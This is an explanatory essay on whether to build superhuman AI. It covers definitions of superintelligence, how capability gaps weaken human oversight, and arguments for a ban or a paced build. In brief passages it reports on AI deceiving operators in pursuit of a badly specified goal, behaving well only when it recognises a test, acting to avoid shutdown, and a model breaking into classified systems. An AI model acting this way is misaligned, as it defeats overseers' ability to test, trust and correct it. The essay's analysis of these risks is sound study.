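# AI that reasons better than people: whether society should want it, and what it would mean for human oversight

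## What "better than us" means, and what oversight is

Superhuman artificial intelligence is AI that does a stated task better than the best human. It has existed in narrow fields for years. Chess programs overtook the strongest grandmasters around the turn of the century. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) judged in *Position*, their framework for grading AI systems, that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, works above the level of the world's top scientists. These programs can do little else, and the current debate is about general reasoning, the ability to work out answers and plans in unfamiliar problems across many fields. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures, notes that many leading AI companies aim within about a decade to build superintelligence,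 meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Whether society should want AI that reasons better than people depends largely on supervision. An editor can usually write the kind of article she edits, and a senior radiologist can read the scans a trainee reads. But people who oversee a system that reasons better than they do have to answer for work they could not have done themselves. How serious this problem is depends on how far ahead the system is, which tasks it is ahead on, and which part of the overseer's job is involved.

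### Task, comparison, margin, reliability

Anyone who claims that an AI is better than people should say at what task, compared with which people, by how much, and how reliably.

Measuring AI by its performance on tasks is a problem because somebody has to choose the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most mental work), points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses it. That party can also widen or narrow the set after seeing the results. The paper also acknowledges that if a system produces expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding further proof of generality can look like metaphysics. That is a good answer for an employer deciding whether to buy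 the system, but it is less useful to an overseer, who has to worry about tasks outside the set.

An AI can be compared with the average person, the best living expert or all humanity working together, and the comparison also depends on which tools people have. Morris and colleagues suggest that a safety test for a self-driving car should compare it with a driver who has modern driver assistance, since an unaided driver is no longer the realistic alternative. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that the human standard keeps moving because people perform better with better technology. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the job. To avoid this problem, the study limits the humans in its comparison to the technology and culture of 2010. The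 choice of tools matters in practice for supervision, since comparing an AI with an overseer who has AI tools is different from comparing it with the same person working alone.

Reliability is the detail that definitions most often leave out. A system can do better than most people on average and still fail in ways no competent person would. Morris and colleagues observe that DALL-E 2, an early image generator, made better pictures than most people can draw, but it also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

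Small failure rates add up over long jobs. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a job has 100 steps with no chance of repair, it finishes the job correctly with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, relates reliability to task length. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length that the system completes 80% of the time. In a simple model where failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then about 0.32h and the 99% horizon about 0.0145h. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would manage jobs of a little over three hours at 80% reliability, and jobs of about nine minutes at 99%. Real failure rates are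 less regular than this, but a system that can do ten-hour jobs may still be reliable enough to leave unsupervised for only a few minutes.

### The definitions, and where they part

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though others date it to 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote the definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good's argument depends on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed people at everything except machine design would not set off the "intelligence explosion" he expected. He expected it because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, can design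 a better machine.

Most later writers borrow their wording from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), he describes a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Artificial Stupidity* proposes holding an AI near human level by restricting its memory, clock speed and electricity, but concedes that a machine slowed this way could still be superior in quality.

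The human standard of comparison also differs between Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. The collective form has to outperform existing organisations, not just individuals, because humanity with its universities and companies already outthinks any single person.

"Virtually all" leaves room for exceptions. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) describes a hypothetical superintelligence that outperforms a human in all but three of twenty domains, and an overseer would want to know which three. The paper contrasts this system with a "savant", such as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding program, which greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains.

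Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with several levels. "Competent" performance is at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, "Expert" the 90th, and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues call a general system at the top level artificial superintelligence. They don't set the share of tasks that counts as "most," but they expect it to be very high, though below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that this scheme classifies systems as either narrow or general. They grade breadth too, in five steps.

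The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks governments for a prohibition, so its wording could matter more than a scholar's. Its one-sentence demand does not define superintelligence, but the paragraph above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The campaign's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the phrase "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", which drops "significantly" and changes "essentially all" to "most". Neither text makes clear whether "all humans" means each person individually or everyone together.

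Other writers do specify that a superintelligence must outperform groups of people, not just individuals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the word for AI capable of feats that "no human or even collection of humans" can perform. Genewein and colleagues set the most demanding standard. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

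| Definition | Tasks | Human side | Margin | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | all intellectual activities | the cleverest individual | "far" | none given |
| Bostrom | virtually all domains of interest | humans | "greatly" | none given |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | most cognitive tasks | every human | any lead | none given |
| Future of Life Institute, petition | essentially all cognitive tasks | all humans | "significantly" | none given |
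| Hardin, press release | most cognitive tasks | all humans | any lead | none given |
| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all tasks | tens of thousands of experts over ten years | about ten times faster | "reliably", with no rate |

These differences lead to different ratings of the same machine. Morris and colleagues rate the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman, their top level, and place AlphaGo, the Go program, and Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level below. Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo superhuman. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. Morris and colleagues describe their placements as approximate, but the match records suggest that reliability explains this one. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol in 2016, and Deep Blue lost one to Kasparov in the match it won, while Stockfish does not lose to people.

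The stakes are higher with a possible future system that is slightly better than the best individual in every field but would still lose to a well-run research institute. It counts as a superintelligence on Morris and colleagues' scale, but its lead is too small to meet Good's or Bostrom's standard. Genewein and colleagues would place it somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. A ban that used the press release's wording would cover this system, but one that used the petition's wording probably would not.

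### How far ahead

Chess has a proper measure of margin. The Elo system gives every player a rating, and the gap D between two ratings predicts the weaker player's expected score per game, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The formula gives equally rated players an expected score of 50% each. The weaker player's expected score falls to 24% with a gap of 200 points, 9% with 400, and about 1% with 800 (1/(1 + 100)), which could mean one win in a hundred games or two draws. Each 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B 400 above C, then A should score 100 times as much as C in games between them. Elo can therefore predict results between players who have never met, while a league table only ranks them.

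Even on this scale, two players' games against each other are not enough to measure a very large gap. At 1,600 points, the weaker player's expected score is one in ten thousand. A person who has lost a hundred games in a row cannot tell from those games whether the opponent is 800 points ahead or 1,600. To find out, somebody has to match the machine against other machines. Similarly, an overseer who knows only that the system always wins does not know the capability gap, which is how much better the AI is than its overseer at the task.

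General reasoning has no such scale, because it has no single game and often no agreed result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system scores 95 out of 100 on mathematical proof and 40 on running a research project, while a scientist scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the system leads by 67.5 to 65. If the project counts twice as much, the scientist leads by 66.7 to 58.3. No fact about the system or the scientist determines the weights. Bostrom's quality form raises a further difficulty. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, illustrates it with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, and ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one, but it is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of a person's thinking by ten.

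There is a formal answer to the weighting problem, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Simple environments therefore count for more. Nobody can compute K in general, so the score is an idea of a scale and cannot serve as a measurement. Its weights also reflect simplicity and take no account of what people care about. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, say that they do not use it literally, and they consider restricting it to tasks of current and future human interest, which brings back the problem of choosing them. Some critics go further and deny that intelligence is a single scale at all.

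### An uneven profile

Without a common scale, present systems are best described task by task, and their abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI, a bar they set no higher than median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

Genewein and colleagues list impressive results that today's frontier systems can reach only at high cost. In mathematics, these include a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Another run produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of an argument. In software, AI translated a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also found nearly a thousand flaws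 in the Linux kernel that let a local user gain extra privileges, and drafted patches for them.

Not every result on the list has been confirmed. Genewein and colleagues write of "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, and people still have to check these. The list also includes only successes, with no count of failed attempts, so it shows what the systems can do at their best but not how often they do it.

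The profile also changes over time. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the best language models "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but "Emerging" in mathematics, which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Three years later, some of the most striking results are in mathematics. A laboratory that had planned its human review around the 2023 profile would have hired the wrong reviewers. Morris and colleagues recommended that each model's documentation set out its mix of levels, which helps only if somebody keeps it up to date.

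Because AI abilities are uneven, the capability gap between a system and its overseer varies from task to task, and can vary within a single job. Oversight therefore becomes difficult before AI reaches superintelligence. A system that is worse than the median person at many things can already produce a proof that its overseer could not have found.

### Capability, alignment and power

A system's capability, alignment and power are separate properties. Capability is how well it can perform tasks. Alignment is how closely its aims match what the people responsible for it intend. Power is what it can bring about through the accounts it can use, the machines it controls and the people who act on its advice. The chess engine Stockfish plays at a superhuman level but has no power beyond the board, while a crude trading program with access to a bank's funds has little capability and a good deal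 of power.

Public debate often treats these as the same thing. The actor Stephen Fry, in the press release for the petition, says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. None of the definitions in the table implies that. His claim is a prediction about where such capability would lead, and it may be right, but it needs its own argument. Good treated capability and control as separate matters. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

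Morris and colleagues separate capability from autonomy in their framework, and they define six levels of autonomy. At the lowest level people work without AI. At the next four the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and at the highest it is an agent, which pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible but does not oblige anyone to use them. A hospital could keep a very strong system as a consultant that gives advice only when a doctor asks. Even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, since, as Genewein and colleagues stress, physics and the theory of computation limit any machine.

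The separation between capability and power also has limits, because an AI could use its capability to gain power that nobody granted it. Morris and colleagues warn that an AI able to outperform its operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

### The parts of oversight

Oversight means that people decide what an AI may do, watch and judge what it does, and can correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, defines it as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Somebody has to hold the role and be trained for it. The framework measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

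One of their examples is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. Setting limits means deciding which scans the tool may read and what may happen without a doctor. Monitoring means watching the system as it runs, as a clinical safety officer does when looking for signs of drift. Judging outputs means deciding whether a particular diagnosis is right, as a senior radiologist does. Correcting or stopping ranges from overruling one report to retraining or withdrawing the tool. Different people can do these jobs at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the tool behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts.

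A capability gap does not weaken every part of oversight equally. Someone who supervises the chess engine Stockfish can decide which games it plays and how long it may think, see whether it keeps to the rules and whether it wins, and switch it off. But she cannot tell whether its twenty-third move was a good one. The gap first weakens her ability to judge outputs, and this makes her other powers less useful, because a person who cannot recognise a bad output does not know when to use the switch. Gaube and colleagues say more generally that intervention requires both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out.

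Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective, each of which is harder to achieve when AI reasons much better than people. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence, so they must be able to do the work themselves. Error detection requires errors that the overseer can see. Synergy, where the human and the AI together outperform either alone, requires a person to overrule the system when it is wrong and trust it when it is right. An overseer who is seldom right when disagreeing with the AI will do harm by intervening often. They warn most strongly against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

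European law requires several of these parts. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

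None of this is binding yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. With exceptions for some police and border work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They can do this by comparing a face with a photograph, but the article has no comparable procedure for an output that neither of them could have produced.

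## The case for not building it until control is shown

The most cautious position in the debate is that nobody should build superintelligence until its developers can show that people would stay in control of it. The argument has four premises:

1. A system that reasons better than everyone can defeat the measures its overseers devise.
2. No known method makes the aims of such a system reliable.
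3. A failure could be irreversible.
4. The people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.

The argument depends most on its premise about aims. If developers had a reliable method of alignment, a system's ability to defeat them would matter much less, because the system would have no reason to use that ability. Research could also overturn this premise, so many supporters ask for a delay rather than a permanent ban.

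Supporters want control shown in advance because losing it could be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from failures, but only when they can try again afterward. The risk also adds up across developers. If ten companies each build a superintelligence, and each runs an independent 2% risk of losing control for good, the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.98^10, or about 82%. One company making its own system safe doesn't protect anyone from the other nine, so supporters want a rule that binds every developer.

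The premise about consent would hold even if every company solved alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, warns that superintelligences would then obey "a tiny handful of people".

### Evidence for the premises

A system that reasons better than its overseers still needs some way to act before it can defeat them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that such a system could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could also design viruses or carry out cyberattacks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the head of the US National Security Agency in Persuasion as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all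 of "our classified systems" within hours. If the quotation is accurate, strong defences can already fail against a system well short of superintelligence. Whether a system would attack without being asked depends on its aims.

According to International Business Times, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level, and that the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. Engineers also cannot inspect what a system is planning, because they grow neural networks from data rather than designing them part by part. Yudkowsky refuses to put a percentage on the risk, because he thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies.

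Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand about 3% of what happens inside AI models. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can confirm what a system aims at. It is a weaker reason to expect those aims to be lethal, but the case for waiting doesn't require showing that they are.

Some people inside the companies share this concern. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he called the risk from present models low. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable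 estimate, but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. These figures are expert judgements not based on measurement, but even if they are ten times too high, the chance of human extinction would still be one in a hundred.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that current systems are nowhere near people's general capabilities. If she is right, the matter is less urgent, but that refutes none of the four premises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that people who think superintelligence is years away should expect a ban on it to stop very little in the meantime.

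### The petition and the bill

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, turned this argument into a public demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The first condition addresses the argument's premises about control, and the second addresses its premise about consent. Because the statement requires both, the public could refuse a system that scientists had judged safe. In Hardin's press release, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out the need for public buy-in.

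The signatories have unusually varied backgrounds. They include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry; and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October 2025. The petition's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, so most people signed in the first ten days. A list of open letters on the institute's main site gives 134,015 for the same statement, with no explanation of the difference.

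Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would make the prohibition permanent and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill defines a system as advanced if its training used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations.

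The day after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. Common Dreams reported that she and Sanders repeated the call later that month, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Both versions of the bill went to committee. Any version that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto the bill.

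### What polls show about consent

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the petition. Its pollster surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the description that respondents read, of systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Afterwards 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That figure combines two answers, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates: 30% said never, and 34% said only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

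The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible", and presents this as the share who support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. That probably understates support for the status quo, because another 11% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which is arguably what they do now. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes this 11% and people who were unsure.

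In the poll, 72% of people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, against 49% of those who scored badly. The test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so high scorers were more likely to have a reason to worry. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people become more cautious as they learn more. Respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open than average to unrestricted development.

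Some answers also conflict. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular policy, so at least a few must have supported both.

Independent pollsters in 2026 mostly asked about AI in general. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

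Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same survey in six Western countries, indicates that the pause option described today's AI as good enough, which may have made it easier to choose. Support for a pause in those countries ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September, found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it. Most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

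People give firmer answers when a question names superintelligence. In a Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, 58% opposed companies building superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill, but its question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban.

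Considered consent requires people to understand the choice, weigh what they would give up and stand by their answer. A poll answered minutes after reading a description cannot show that they have done so. Polls are better evidence that consent is missing, which is enough for the argument, and none of these found a majority for building superintelligence quickly. They do not show that the public has thought the matter through and refused. CBS's respondents wanted both a slowdown and a lead over China, and nobody made them choose between the two. People who would have to wait longer for new treatments have not agreed to a delay either. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* mentions one reply to Ansari from someone who claimed to have terminal lung cancer and hoped that AI research would find a cure.

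### The threshold and the proof

One objection to a ban is that nobody can say exactly what it would forbid. Even accounts of the Sanders and Casar bill differ. In a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, while The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A system exactly as capable as people would be illegal only under the first wording.

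The policy analyst Dean Ball pressed this point when the petition appeared, arguing that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and he has a point. An inspector can find out a child's age, but a developer may not know how capable a system will be until after training it. A legal limit would therefore have to be set well below the dangerous level, and it would cover some harmless systems. The bill limits training operations, which people can count in advance. But better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, so the bill would have officials revise the limit every year.

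Ball worried mainly about waiting until superintelligence is "proven safe", because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He said he would have kept quiet about a petition that simply said "never". The actual petition asks for scientific consensus and does not mention proof. Thezvi agrees that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, but thinks developers should have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things.

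It would be hard to show even that by testing alone. If a system fails in a fraction r of cases, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − r)^n, so testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that r is below one in 10,000. Those tests must also resemble real use, and a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Scientists would therefore need to understand why a system behaves as it does, and judging by Amodei's 3%, they seem a long way from that. The standard could be met in principle, but with present knowledge a conditional ban would work much like an indefinite one. The petition also does not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

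### Whether a treaty could be enforced

In *Persuasion* in June 2026, Miotti proposed that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" international treaty. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. Yudkowsky had gone further in *Time* in 2023, writing that countries should be prepared to destroy by airstrike any data centre that breaks the limits.

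Miotti thinks governments could verify a ban because advanced AI depends on few suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the American company NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips. The largest data centres also use as much power as small cities, so they are easy to find by satellite.

Satellites can show a data centre's location and size, but not which program it is running. Since Miotti's ban would leave ordinary AI legal, inspectors would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training inside the same buildings. They would need access to the machines or reliable reporting from the chips.

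Miotti also concedes that verification will get harder as algorithms and chips improve. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After ten years it would need about 98, which would fit in an ordinary building. A treaty that relies on counting large data centres might delay such a system by a decade, and the value of that delay would depend on what researchers learned about control.

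Miotti compares his proposal with nuclear non-proliferation and points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The world has survived those failures because a state can own a weapon without using it. If he is right that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, building one in secret could be enough to cause a disaster.

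### If rivals go on

The most influential objection in Washington is that China would continue if the United States stopped. Representative Ritchie Torres told a June 2025 hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower that sets the rules for everyone else, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who testified at the same hearing, described the race as "humanity against time".

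How strong the objection is depends on what each government expects the other to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10, a loss of control at −100, and a world where nobody builds at 0. Let p be the chance that people lose control once anyone builds. If the rival has stopped, building alone is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p

which is negative once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A government that accepts an estimate like Hubinger's should therefore prefer that both sides stop.

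If the rival carries on, staying out is worth −10(1 − p) − 100p. Joining a race with even odds of winning is worth −100p, which is better for any p below 1, unless the competition makes a loss of control more likely. With p at 10%, racing would have to add nine percentage points to the risk before staying out became better. So a government could accept all four premises and still race because it expected its rival to. The Sanders and Casar bill does not solve this alone, since it would bind only American developers. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, an October 2026 petition led by online video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

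The US government currently refuses to slow down. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls and outside assessments. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the commitments are voluntary, though the text says it may make sense to turn them into law over time. The commitments cover how companies manage their systems but do not limit how capable those systems may become.

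Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold discussions on AI (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Talks could help each side judge whether the other would accept a halt and the inspections needed to verify it. But as long as Trump opposes slowing down, American negotiators cannot offer to halt in exchange for China doing the same.

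## The case for building it at a governed pace

Some leading AI developers accept much of the argument for caution but still want to build superintelligence. They believe it could prevent most of the disease and early death that people now treat as unavoidable, so never building it would also lead to deaths. They think the safe way to build it is to develop AI no faster than safety work can keep up.

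Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of this position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, helping to cure most diseases, extend the human lifespan, treat mental illness and speed up growth in poor countries. He thought, though, that sharing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort. He returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he mentions that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived.

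In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Supporters of a ban disagree with Amodei mainly about this claim, since they think nobody yet knows how to make such a system's aims reliable, however careful its developers are.

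### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives. If the delay also lowered the risk of human extinction by d, it would save an expected 8 billion × d lives, so it breaks even when

d = 60 million / 8 billion = 0.0075

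or 0.75 percentage points. A two-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 points, and a ten-year ban by 7.5 points or somewhat more, because the people now alive would be getting older.

Whether a delay can pass this test depends on the initial risk. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research. If the risk of extinction is 10%, two years of research would have to remove about 15% of that risk, which seems a modest amount. If the risk is 1%, a two-year delay would cause more deaths than it could prevent, even if the research eliminated the risk. Someone who thinks the danger is small can therefore oppose slowing down without being indifferent to extinction.

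Assuming that the technology would prevent every death gives the highest estimate of the harm from delay. If it prevented half of those deaths, the break-even point would fall to about 0.38 points. New treatments also have to go through clinical trials and reach patients, and researchers could keep using existing AI systems while developers slowed work on the next ones.

Counting years of life can lower the threshold further, because most people who die in a given year are old. If better medicine would have given each of them ten more years, and extinction would take 40 years from the average living person, the threshold is 0.75 × 10/40, or about 0.19 points. But if the technology could make old people young again, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many years as a child, and the threshold would return to about 0.75 points.

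The break-even point depends most on whether we count future people. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, while a year's delay would not. If we count ten future people for each person alive now, extinction would mean the loss of 88 billion lives, and the break-even point drops to about 0.07 percentage points. With a much larger future population, almost any reduction in risk would justify a year's wait. People who think we owe nothing to those who may never exist would keep the original figure.

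### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks critics are wrong to compare superintelligence to Russian roulette, because 170,000 people already die every day. He instead compares the decision about developing it to a heart patient's decision about whether and when to have a risky operation.

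He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

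(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that people would live another 1,400 years. If successful AI raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%. The calculation also values every extra year equally. Someone who values 1,400 years only twice as highly as 40 should refuse any risk above 50%. Bostrom considers people who value additional years less, and still finds that high risks are often worth taking.

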